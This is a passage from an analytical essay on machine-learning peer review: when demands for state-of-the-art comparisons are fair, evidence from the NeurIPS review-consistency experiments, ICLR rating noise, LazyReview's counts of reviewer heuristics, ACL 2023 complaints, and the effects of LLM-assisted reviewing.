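If the paper claims that the small model is the most accurate one available, the comparison refutes it, as long as both models were tested on the same words and the gap is not due to chance. On a test of 10,000 words, the small model makes 900 mistakes and the large one 650, a gap that chance would almost never produce. On a test of 400 words, they make 36 and 26 mistakes, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five, if each word counts as a separate trial. The reviewer would then need a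 bigger test before calling the claim false.

The paper might instead claim that this is the most accurate model that runs on one GPU. If the large model needs eight GPUs, its 93.5% is irrelevant, but a reviewer can still fairly ask about a version that fits on one. A compressed version that scores 91.8% would make the claim false, while one that scores 90.2% would not. The two models should also get equal tuning. An author who tries 200 settings for the small model and leaves the compressed one on its defaults repeats the mistake that Musgrave and colleagues found.

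Now suppose the author used the small model to study a century of letters and concluded that writers gradually stopped spelling "their" as "ther". If the model misses "ther" more often in later letters, perhaps because the handwriting changed and the transcriptions got worse, it could create a decline that never happened. A reviewer could fairly ask the author to check a few hundred words from each decade by hand. The existence of a more accurate model does not make the conclusion true or false, and a higher overall score would not settle the matter, since a model that is right 93.5% of the time could have this fault while one that is right 91.0% of the time does not.

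### A test for reviewers

These cases suggest a test for reviewers to apply before asking for a comparison. They should be able to describe a possible result and name a claim in the paper that it would disprove or seriously weaken. If they can, they are asking for evidence. If no result would affect any claim, the experiment might still be interesting, but its absence is no reason to reject the paper.

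The comparison also has to stay within the limits stated in the claim, such as using one GPU, and the authors have to be able to run it. A request that would use up a doctoral student's computing budget for a year may be relevant but is not practical. The student can then make a narrower claim, which the reviewer should accept.

ACL Rolling Review similarly tells reviewers that falling short of the state of the art is not a problem if the authors never claimed to reach it, and that a paper only needs enough evidence for its own claims. Reviewers who believe an extra comparison is essential have to justify it, and they should name the missing methods instead of just complaining that the baselines are out of date. They may count a missing reference as a weakness only if the work came out at least three months before the deadline. Applying the same limit to comparisons would protect the student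 who sees a stronger system appear a week before submitting.

A paper's claims can be hard to identify. An introduction can recommend a method to everybody without calling it "most accurate", and a reviewer may reasonably treat that recommendation as a claim. For example, comparison with prompting mattered for papers that presented activation steering as a practical way to control a model, even if they did not promise better results.

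Authors can also narrow a claim until almost nothing could refute it. Someone may have the most accurate spelling model for one GPU, letters from a single county and files under 200 megabytes. If the reviewer thinks nobody needs such a model, they should say so, so that the area chair can weigh that opinion openly. Requesting another experiment instead would hide the opinion and waste the author's time.

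The test also means that a count of reviewers' requests cannot alone show how many were fair. Two reviewers may ask for the same baseline in the same words, but only one request may be fair because the papers make different claims.

### Closed models as baselines

The strongest method is sometimes a closed commercial model, which outsiders can use only through the company that owns it. Companies usually disclose little about how they trained these models, and they can change or withdraw them at any time. In April 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the state of the art, Anna Rogers argued that closed models should not become universal baselines as BERT had been. Willison (2023) quoted her proposed rule on his blog: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

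One reason for caution is test contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test material. Suppose an editor had published the old letters online with modern spellings beside the originals. A large model trained on that edition might score 93.5% partly from memory and do much worse on letters that weren't in its training data. If the company keeps that data secret, neither the author nor the reviewer can check for contamination.

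ACL Rolling Review now has a less strict rule than the one Rogers proposed. Reviewers may ask for a comparison with a closed model if it bears directly on the paper's claims. The guidelines also warn about contamination and against assuming that only the "best" models can answer scientific questions.

The less strict rule fits the test better. If the author says that the small model is the most accurate system available, and a closed model does better on newly transcribed letters that nobody has put online, the claim is false even if outsiders cannot explain why. The author can avoid the comparison by claiming only to have the best open model. A closed model does not affect the claim about one GPU, since researchers cannot run it on their own hardware, and it is no more relevant to the history of "ther" than an open model is. But the rule Rogers proposed has the practical advantage of being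 hard to misread. Under the less strict rule, a hurried reviewer can easily persuade themselves that a comparison with the latest commercial model is relevant to almost any claim.

Neither rule would keep closed models out of the results. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write training examples for AxBench, and Yang and colleagues used the same model to judge how well replies expressed a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that the AxBench judge had given a zero for concept, even though they were about the requested concept or something very close to it. If a company changes a model used as the judge, the scores of every method in the table can change, including the open ones.

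## The view that chance and crowding explain most rejections

A reviewer who complains that the phone program falls short of the state of the art may be taking a shortcut or making a fair point. The difference hardly matters if three other reviewers would have accepted the paper. People who hold this third view think most rejected authors were unlucky, and that researchers who write niche papers sometimes mistake bad luck for bias.

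Rejection surprises many authors. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors how likely their papers were to be accepted (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26%. Somebody who expected to succeed will look for an explanation, and the author of an unusual paper can conclude that reviewers disliked the topic. But if every paper has a one-in-four chance, about 42% of authors who submit three niche papers will have all three rejected, even if no reviewer minds their topics.

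### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who makes it. In 2014, the program chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They later published the full results as *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers or area chairs. The committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on 203.

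| | 2014 | 2021 | Random choice at 2021's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Share of one committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The two committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers, but of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. The overall rate is lower because two committees that each reject most papers will agree on many rejections however they choose.

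The 57% that Rogers and Augenstein mistook for a share of all papers comes from Price (2014), a guest blog post written the week the results came out. Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers and that each had a target acceptance rate of 22.5%, or 37 or 38 papers. If each committee rejected 21 or 22 of the papers the other accepted, that is about 57%. But the committees actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) restated Price's estimate as a 43% chance that NeurIPS would accept an accepted paper again. That figure could still be right for the conference as a whole, because the sample was small and Cortes and Lawrence put the chance between 38% and 64%.

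The 2021 figures also need a small correction because they include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These papers could not produce a disagreement. Huang (2026) excluded them in *The Review Lottery* and found that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest. Some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier, which may have increased disagreement.

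Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

Price suggested a simple model in which reviewers reliably reject half of all papers and flip a coin for the rest. For 166 papers, this predicts about 21 that both committees accept, 41 or 42 on which they disagree, and 104 that both reject. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101. Price pointed out that quite different models would fit too, including one with a few certain acceptances and a lottery for everything else. However, Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Among rejected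 papers, those with higher scores tended to get somewhat more citations later, but this was not true of accepted papers.

### The objection an author happens to get

Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong with a paper. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2021 experiment by splitting the reviews into individual claims. Only 34.3% of a reviewer's claims also came up in the other committee. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would raise.

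An author who blames a rejection on one complaint about the state of the art may have happened to get a reviewer who would make it. Other reviewers might have accepted the paper or rejected it for its writing. The text of one review is therefore poor evidence of what the field thinks, although the complaint can still do harm.

Some disagreement between reviewers comes from different interests rather than carelessness. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a submission on which half of the reviewers looked for novelty in the method and half in the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. John Langford's post *The NIPS experiment* suggests that people at a broad conference may disagree substantially about what is important. An author whose paper goes to reviewers with the wrong interests is still unlucky, but those reviewers might judge a different paper very well.

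### Crowding near the cutoff at ICLR

Arbuzov and colleagues looked for the effect of growth in the public ratings from ICLR 2023 to 2027. They mainly used ratings from before reviewers and authors had finished their discussion, because reviewers influence each other later. They assume that each paper has some quality *s* and that a reviewer's impression of it is

x = s + e

where *e* is an error drawn afresh for each review. They set the variance of quality across papers to 1 and call the variance of the errors, *v*, the review noise. Two impressions of the same paper then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + v). A correlation of 1 would mean identical readings, and 0 would mean that one says nothing about the other.

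Nobody can observe *s* or *e*, but the pattern of ratings shows roughly how large *v* must be. At ICLR 2027, 764 papers received the lowest rating from all three reviewers. If the ratings had nothing to do with the paper, only about 247 would have. Arbuzov and colleagues chose the value of *v* and the cutoffs between rating levels that made the observed patterns most likely.

For each year, they then simulated a conference that accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, and counted how often it rejected a paper in the top tenth by quality.

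| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Review noise | Correlation between two readings | Top-tenth papers rejected in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.31 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3.58 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 4.21 | 0.19 | 25% |

A coarser rating scale and fewer reviews, rather than noise, explain most of the jump in 2027. ICLR cut its scale from six levels to four that year, and papers had about 3.1 reviews each by early November, compared with 3.9 the year before. When Arbuzov and colleagues changed only the noise to its 2027 level, the simulated conference rejected between 18% and 19% of papers in the top tenth. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of all papers tied at exactly the cutoff average, and the simulation chose among them at random.

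The slower rise before that came from crowding. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among the ratings of a single paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so reviewers hadn't become more erratic. The variance between papers also fell, from 0.73 to 0.49. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and more papers bunched around the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Arbuzov and colleagues don't know whether the submissions became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give an 8.

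Whether luck appears to have grown depends on which ratings one uses. Huang found no robust trend in ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025, and Arbuzov and colleagues found none in the final scores either. After discussion, reviewers of the same paper agree much more. But at NeurIPS 2021, the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If ICLR is similar, discussion makes a paper's reviewers agree more with each other but not much more with another group of reviewers. Huang still estimates that a second set of reviewers would change the decision on 20% to 25% of papers, so the argument that luck matters does not require luck to have grown.

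### How a shared dislike disappears

In all these models, "quality" means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. Arbuzov and colleagues say explicitly that this includes shared taste. If every reviewer finds historical spelling dull, then in the model a paper on historical spelling has low quality and rejecting it is not a mistake.

A dislike of niche papers that all reviewers share can even make reviewing look more reliable. At ICLR 2025, the variance was 2.05 among a paper's ratings and 0.49 between papers, so two ratings of the same paper have a correlation of 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05), or about 0.19. If a tenth of submissions were niche but otherwise as good as the rest, and every reviewer started taking one point off them, reviewers of the same paper would disagree as much as before, but the variance between papers would rise by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09, to 0.58. The correlation would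 rise to about 0.22.

The NeurIPS experiments have the same limitation, because the chairs drew both committees from one pool of reviewers. A prejudice common to the pool would lead both committees to reject a paper, and the rejections would count as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would be consistent but wrong. They add that if reviewers are going to make errors, variation might prevent "a particular type of paper being consistently discriminated against".

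Removing luck could therefore make things worse for niche authors. Liu and colleagues propose giving all reviewers of a paper the same checklist of possible problems. They split the error in a paper's average score into two parts:

expected squared error = variance + bias²

A checklist reduces the variance by drawing reviewers' attention to the same points, but adds bias if it leads them all to neglect something else. Liu and colleagues simulated reviewers with language models and found that the best checklist cut the total error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for ICLR papers. But they measured error against the average opinion of all eligible reviewers working without a checklist, so a prejudice that reviewers already share counts as correct.

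*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) has a similar problem. It proposes that twenty other authors sort short summaries of each paper before the best go on to full review. In a simulation with ICLR 2027's noise, this sorting found 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three ordinary reviews. But the paper acknowledges that its model cannot show whether the sorting would favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute.

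### A small penalty at the cutoff

Suppose reviewers take an average of 0.3 points off niche papers. On ICLR's 2025 scale, where a 5 was just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 just above it, this could mean that three reviewers in ten give a 5 instead of a 6, and few authors or area chairs would notice.

If a paper has three reviews and its ratings have a variance of 2.05 around their expected value, the average rating has a standard deviation of √(2.05 / 3), or about 0.83 points. If the conference accepts papers whose average reaches the cutoff, a paper whose expected rating is exactly at the cutoff gets in half the time. With the penalty, its average must be at least 0.3 points, or 0.36 standard deviations, above its expected value. If the average follows a normal distribution, that happens about 36% of the time.

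| Expected rating before any penalty | Chance without penalty | Chance with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the cutoff | 99% | 98% |
| 1 point above | 89% | 80% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 36% |
| 1 point below | 11% | 6% |

A small shared penalty barely changes a brilliant paper's chance of acceptance, but it cuts the chance of a paper near the cutoff by more than a quarter. ICLR papers have crowded towards the cutoff, so such a penalty now affects more of them.

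More reviews would not help the penalised paper. With twelve reviews, the average score varies much less, and the paper at the cutoff would be accepted only 23% of the time. Averaging more reviews reduces the effect of individual errors but not the penalty, because every reviewer applies it.

An author could never detect a difference between 50% and 36% from their own rejections. It would take about 200 niche papers and 200 mainstream ones, all at the cutoff, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual standard of statistical significance.

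### When disagreement hurts an unusual paper

Unusual papers may also divide reviewers more sharply. Disagreement helps a paper that most groups of reviewers would reject and hurts one that most would accept. Suppose the variance among a paper's ratings is 4 instead of 2.05, with no penalty. If the expected rating is one point below the cutoff, the chance of acceptance rises from 11% to 19%, because the paper is more likely to get three enthusiastic reviewers. If the expected rating is one point above the cutoff, the chance falls from 89% to 81%.

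Area chairs may also react to disagreement itself. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied 23,444 ICLR papers and found a similar pattern. Accepted papers had more disagreement than rejected ones when their average score was below 5, and less when it was borderline or high. But the effect seems small. In Huang's model, an extra point of standard deviation among a paper's scores hurts its chances about as much as lowering its average by 0.04 points. The shared penalty of 0.3 is more than seven times as large.

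One hostile reviewer is often less of a problem than authors fear. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at ICLR 2025 papers that had a single rating at least two points below all the others. ICLR accepted 35% of them, compared with 29% of papers that had the same average rating but no such outlier. In about half of the cases, the low-scoring reviewer later raised the rating. ICLR accepted 53% of those papers and 19% of the rest. The records don't show whether the higher rating led to the acceptance or followed it.

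This suggests that a niche author is better off with two supporters and one critic than with three mildly bored reviewers. The critic may want a missing comparison, which the author can supply during the discussion. If three reviewers each take a fraction of a point off for the topic, they may not say so, and then the author has nothing to answer.

### Why luck cannot explain a lasting gap

Chance affects a topic's acceptance rate less when the topic has more submissions. If every submission has a 30% chance of acceptance, a topic with 20 submissions could easily have four accepted one year and eight the next. For a group of 2,000 submissions, the acceptance rate would fall between 28% and 32% about 95% of the time. Out of 100 small topics, about three would fall below their usual rate five years in a row by chance alone, and complaints would probably come from researchers in those topics.

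If a gap in acceptance rates between topics persists as the number of papers grows, something besides luck must be causing it. Submissions on some topics might be weaker, or reviewers might share a preference or hold some topics to a stricter standard. Luck in the reviews does not easily explain Xu and colleagues' finding that papers with the same score have different chances of acceptance in different topics.

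Reviewers could also be noisier on some topics than on others. Tran and colleagues simulated repeat reviews of accepted ICLR 2020 papers and found that 59% of those on computer vision would be accepted again, compared with 68% of those on theory. But if reviewers simply guessed more on niche papers, the acceptance rate of those papers would tend to rise, because most submissions fall below the cutoff and noisier ratings would move more papers above it than below it.

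Noise and bias can coexist. Tran and colleagues found that papers from the ten highest-ranked universities were more likely to be accepted than other papers with the same average score, a difference equivalent to an extra 0.15 points. Luck also strongly affected decisions at the same conference.

The same is true in the example of the 0.3-point penalty. Out of 100 niche papers at the cutoff, the conference would reject about 50 without the penalty and 64 with it. The penalty causes 14 of those 64 rejections and the other 50 would have happened by chance anyway, but none of the rejected authors could tell which group they were in.

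## How often reviewers ask for better results or more comparisons

If reviewers use benchmark results as a shortcut, they should often fault papers for not reaching the state of the art, even papers that never claimed to. The closest thing to a direct count comes from NLP. In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 684 reviews of 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review in 2022 for the heuristics that the service asks reviewers to avoid.

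They looked only at the part of each review that summarises weaknesses. The language model GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages that might fit one of the heuristics. Three people checked 100 of these and judged that 74 fit. If the same share holds for the rest, a review contained nearly two such passages on average. The true number may be higher, because they did not check the text that GPT-4 had passed over.

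NLP researchers then sorted 500 of the passages by type. The most common type was a request for an extra experiment without proper justification, followed by complaints about a lack of novelty and about language errors. All three were more common than any of the objections that the results fell short of the state of the art, that the paper lacked a comparison with the latest method, or that its topic was too niche.

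This weakens the popular complaint in its usual form. When reviewers made hasty remarks in these reviews, they more often said that the paper wasn't novel, or that its English was poor, than that it failed to beat the best published result. But the ranking depends on how one draws the categories. If a reviewer of the student's phone program asks for a test of a compressed medium network, that could count as an extra experiment or as a missing comparison, and a demand split between two labels looks rarer than it is. This problem is general. The list of weaknesses in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), for example, has separate topics called "Lack of comparisons" and "Missing baseline comparisons".

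Purkayastha and colleagues also trained a language model to label the remaining 1,276 passages. Requests for extra experiments were still the most common, but complaints about the state of the art and about novelty were more common than in the passages experts labelled. The change of labeller is a likelier cause than the one they suggest, that fast progress in machine learning makes the best results go out of date quickly. Both sets of passages came from the same reviews, so fast progress can't explain the difference, and in one test the model gave the same label as the experts only 59% of the time.

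### What the labels mean

The experts often disagreed with each other. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if two people agree on 60% of passages and would agree on 17% by chance, kappa is (0.60 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.52.

Two doctoral students who had only the official guidelines reached an agreement of 0.31 on 50 passages. They could usually tell when a passage was harmless but struggled to say which heuristic a bad one used. Agreement rose to 0.38 on the same passages after Purkayastha and colleagues expanded the definitions, and to 0.52 on 50 new passages after they added examples. A second group, who had not helped to write the instructions, reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48 at the same three stages. Clearer instructions probably helped, but even the final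 labels are very open to dispute, and small differences between rare categories mean little.

Some of the examples are also debatable. The example for "too niche" comes from a review that asks how a method would handle news about events for which it has no existing cluster of articles. That sounds more like a doubt about the method than a dislike of the topic.

The labellers also worked from the review alone, without the paper, though they could set a passage aside if they needed the paper to judge it. This especially affects the most common label, because only the paper shows which claims another experiment would test. A reviewer who writes "compare with a compressed large model" and gives no reason looks lazy, even if the result could refute one of those claims. Another reviewer might spend a paragraph defending a comparison that has no bearing on any claim. The count therefore shows how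 often reviewers fail to explain their demands, and some of those demands will have been fair.

### Rewriting the reviews

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether pointing out lazy passages leads to better reviews. Two doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews using the official guidelines. Two others rewrote the same reviews using the guidelines and with the lazy passages marked. A postdoctoral researcher and another doctoral student then compared the versions in pairs.

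| Versions compared | Marked version more constructive | Better justified | Closer to the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked version against the original | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Marked version against the guidelines-only version | 70% | 70% | 75% |

The second row is more useful, because almost any review would improve if a second person spent time on it. It suggests that specific feedback helps more than a list of rules. But each group had just two people, so much of the difference could have come from one group having more careful writers.

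The students who had only the guidelines often moved a criticism from the weaknesses to the comments and suggestions, where the guidelines say optional experiments belong, instead of rewriting it. Moving a request this way would lower any count that covers only the weaknesses, even though the author still receives it. The experiment also did not measure scores, and a reviewer could justify a demand more politely and still reject the paper.

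### Complaints at ACL 2023

The second source is authors' reports of faulty reviews. At ACL 2023, authors could flag a review for the area chair and say what was wrong with it. Rogers and colleagues report that authors flagged 12.9% of the 12,606 reviews, sometimes for several reasons.

| Complaint | Reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA" | 678 | 5.38% |
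| No sign of expertise | 542 | 4.30% |
| Scores that do not match the text | 448 | 3.55% |
| Not specific enough | 272 | 2.16% |
| Rude or unprofessional | 213 | 1.69% |
| Missing or too short | 205 | 1.63% |
| Wrong expectations for this type of contribution | 152 | 1.21% |

Heuristics were the most common complaint. They account for about one in nineteen of all reviews and 42% of the reviews that authors flagged, so the problem can seem rare or widespread depending on the figure used. The category combines several objections, so the share of all reviews that concerned the state of the art could be anywhere up to 5.38%.

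That is far below the nearly two passages per review that the LazyReview figures imply. The two sources cover different reviews. Labellers also mark every hasty remark, whereas authors have to write out a complaint during a busy week and have little reason to do so if the reviewer liked the paper.

Authors had already seen the scores when they complained, and the scores clearly influenced them. About 95% of complaints concerned reviews that gave a 3 or less out of 5 for soundness or excitement. About 72% of the reviews that nobody flagged also gave a score that low. In a model that controlled for several other factors, a review that was one point lower on both scores had about 2.3 times the odds of a complaint.

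Author complaints are a poor measure of reviewer bias. Suppose two reviewers of a paper about a phone program both write that it misses the state of the art, but one gives the paper a 2 for soundness and the other gives it a 4. The author will probably flag only the first review, although both contain the same remark. A third reviewer might recommend accepting a dull paper because it tops a leaderboard. That reviewer has taken the same shortcut of judging a paper by its benchmark results, but no author would complain. If niche papers get lower scores for any reason, good or bad, their authors will flag more reviews.

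Reviewers who edited their review or joined the discussion had about 37% higher odds of receiving a complaint than those who did neither, so complaints did not track laziness very well either. A few bad reviewers can't explain the total, since authors flagged 1,311 different reviewers, 1,060 of them only once.

The ACL data only weakly support the shortcut view's prediction that outsiders rely on heuristics more than specialists do. Reviewers did not receive significantly fewer complaints when their interests matched the paper's area or when they matched its type of contribution. For papers on languages other than English, reviewers who knew the language had about 23% lower odds of a complaint, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. These figures cover every kind of complaint, including rudeness, so they only roughly test a prediction about benchmark demands.

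### Reviewers who find the subject dull

Reviewers can also mark down a niche paper without asking for anything more. Rogers and colleagues describe reviews that find no serious fault with a paper but still give it a middling score, perhaps because the subject did not interest the reviewer. They cite a 2022 survey by Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers about reviewing at NLP conferences. In it, 54% of reviewers reported papers in the right area whose subject did not interest them, for example because they would have preferred another task, model or dataset, and 45% said the problem was the research question. Over 27% of authors said they had received reviews from someone uninterested in the subject.

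These are percentages of people who have had the experience at some point, so they do not mean that half of all reviews come from bored reviewers. The reviewers' answers are better evidence that such mismatches are common, because reviewers know their own interest, while authors have to guess it from the review.

At ACL 2023, the organisers asked reviewers in advance which areas, languages and types of contribution they wanted to read about. Even so, 28.4% of the reviewers who answered a survey afterwards reported some mismatch with the topic of the papers they were assigned, 13.7% with the methods, 10.4% with the type of contribution and 4.5% with the language. The topic mismatches may have involved other popular subjects just as easily as niche ones.

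Boredom would be hard to detect by counting reviewers' remarks. A bored reviewer may write nothing about benchmarks, or may look for a respectable objection and settle on a missing experiment. LazyReview would record the first review as harmless and the second as a request for more work.

### Requests that authors cannot afford

An extra comparison that takes one laboratory an afternoon may be impossible for another. There is little direct evidence on this. One researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues about a demand for a larger model, but that is a single case.

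*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey from a neighbouring field, asked reviewers what was wrong with the other reviews of papers they had reviewed. "Unrealistic demands for additional work" came up 48 times, a lack of expertise on the topic 23 times, and bias against certain methods, such as strong opposition to qualitative research, 22 times. These answers are in one respect more trustworthy than authors' complaints, because the respondents' own papers were not at stake. But an unrealistic demand in software engineering may mean interviewing fifty more programmers, which has little to do with computing power.

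*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to split 299,168 reviews from ICLR 2020 to 2027 into separate criticisms. In 2027, reviews contained 7.3 criticisms on average, and 18% of all criticisms concerned the scope of the experiments. That is about 1.3 per review, or about four for a paper with three reviews, though some will be duplicates. If each took two days on the student's only GPU, all four would take eight days, which is longer than the week that ACL 2023 gave authors to reply.

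A large laboratory could run all four at once. Making the same requests of everyone can therefore favour authors with more computing power, even if each request is reasonable. Niche authors may have enough computing power, though, and many people working on popular topics don't.

### Reviews written with language models

The LazyReview data date from before reviewers began to use language models widely, and the mix of criticisms has changed since. Gusev found that requests about the scope of experiments rose from 13% of criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 18% in 2027. Requests about statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%, and those about typos from 6% to 1%.

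Part of the rise in requests about scope, from 13% to 18% of criticisms, may have little to do with experiments. Reviewers made about as many criticisms as before, but far fewer concerned the writing, perhaps because authors now polish their papers with language models. Criticisms on other subjects therefore made up a larger share of the total. If they had all grown in proportion, requests about scope would have reached about 16.5%. Gusev also put missing baselines in a separate category, so the rise is not a rise in demands for comparison.

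It is also uncertain how many of these reviews involved a language model. One detector flagged 62.7% of the ICLR 2027 reviews as AI-written or AI-edited, and another flagged 16.8%. Gusev does not claim that language models caused the change.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, between human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers and reviews of the same papers by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the papers had been accepted as talks, a third had been accepted as posters and a third had been rejected. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses raised in the reviews into 14 themes. Complaints about weak or insufficient comparison with baselines were more common in the AI reviews, while human reviewers more often criticised papers for giving too little information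 about computing costs.

The models did this despite instructions that a valuable paper "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results". But they were also told to list strong and weak points as comprehensively as possible, and a missing baseline is easy to add to a long list. Gusev's detectors flagged between 16.5% and 44.6% of the ICLR 2026 reviews, so some of the "human" reviews probably had a language model's help. That would tend to hide a difference between the two groups, so the real gap could be larger.

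An older comparison in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) found that a language model and human reviewers also asked for different things. The model was 2.19 times as likely as the humans to ask for experiments on more datasets, and the humans were 6.71 times as likely as the model to ask for ablation experiments. If that still holds, review by a language model would hurt the Yoruba paper more than a paper on a complicated new network, because there may be no second dataset in Yoruba.

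Evidence from real reviews is less clear. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) classified sentences from ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by subject, up to ICLR 2025. Comments on originality became less frequent after 2023, but comments on comparison with other work did not change substantially as language models spread. Reviewers in those years may have used the models mainly to polish points they had chosen themselves.

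### From a remark to a decision

These counts don't show how many rejections such remarks caused. A reviewer may give a low score because a comparison is missing, cite the missing comparison to justify a score they had already chosen, or suggest adding it in a favourable review. The text can look the same in each case.

The three AI models complained about baselines more often than the human reviewers did, but they did not generally give lower scores. For papers that ICLR had rejected or accepted as posters, the ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human average, and Gemini's were higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave lower ratings than people did only for papers accepted as talks.

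A randomised trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is consistent with this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for finding strengths and weaknesses. Reviews under the looser policy were between 5.5% and 7% longer, but outcomes were nearly the same. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32.

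However, the trial compared policies, and many reviewers did not follow them. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to using one in ways it did not allow. A detector classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser policy. The two groups may therefore have behaved too similarly for the trial to show what happens when a model chooses the criticisms.

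AI-written reviews could still give a criticism more weight by repeating it. Gusev found that in 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper had 4.5 percentage points more of their criticisms in common than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. An area chair who reads about the same missing baseline in two reviews may take this as independent confirmation, even though both reviewers asked similar models.

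Rogers and colleagues found that complaints about reviews predicted the final decision at ACL 2023 better than any other feature of a submission they tested, including its type of contribution and whether it was already online. This comparison left out the review scores, and they point out that authors complain more about negative reviews, so a low score, rather than poor reviewing, may have caused both the complaint and the rejection.

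The effect of a reviewer's objection may depend on which score it lowers. Of the papers that ACL 2023 accepted for the main conference, 39% had one reviewer who was not excited by the work, but only 11% had one who doubted its soundness. Some of the difference arises because reviewers gave low scores for excitement more often. Still, a paper on historical spelling may be harmed less by a reviewer who finds the topic dull than by one who says the paper lacks a baseline.

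## Whether niche papers are accepted less often

ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so anyone can compare how papers on different subjects do there. Xu and colleagues compared 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026. They used software to find topics in the titles and abstracts and then searched for each topic's keywords, so one paper could count towards several topics.

ICLR accepted 30.4% of the papers overall. By topic, the rate ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Some of that spread is due to chance, which alone would make about seven of the 146 topics differ significantly from the average. But 59 topics did, and 19 still did after the strictest correction for running so many tests. For example, the acceptance rate was below average for medical imaging and above average for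 robot manipulation.

But none of the 146 topics is rare. Xu and colleagues included only topics with at least 250 papers over the six years, which excluded more than half of the 322 they first found. A topic with one or two papers a year, such as predicting honey yields, would not appear. The figures are therefore little evidence about papers on niche topics. They mainly show that acceptance varies among subjects that ICLR reviewers see fairly often.

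### Papers with the same score

A low acceptance rate could mean that reviewers dislike a topic or that its papers are weaker. Xu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing papers with similar average ratings. For a score such as 5.0, they kept every paper whose average rating was within 0.125 of it, for example one with ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 6. They then dropped any topic with fewer than 50 such papers and calculated the share that ICLR had accepted in each remaining topic.

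| Average rating | Topics | Accepted overall | Five highest topics | Five lowest topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 76 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 4.5 | 62 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 55 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 40 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 36 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

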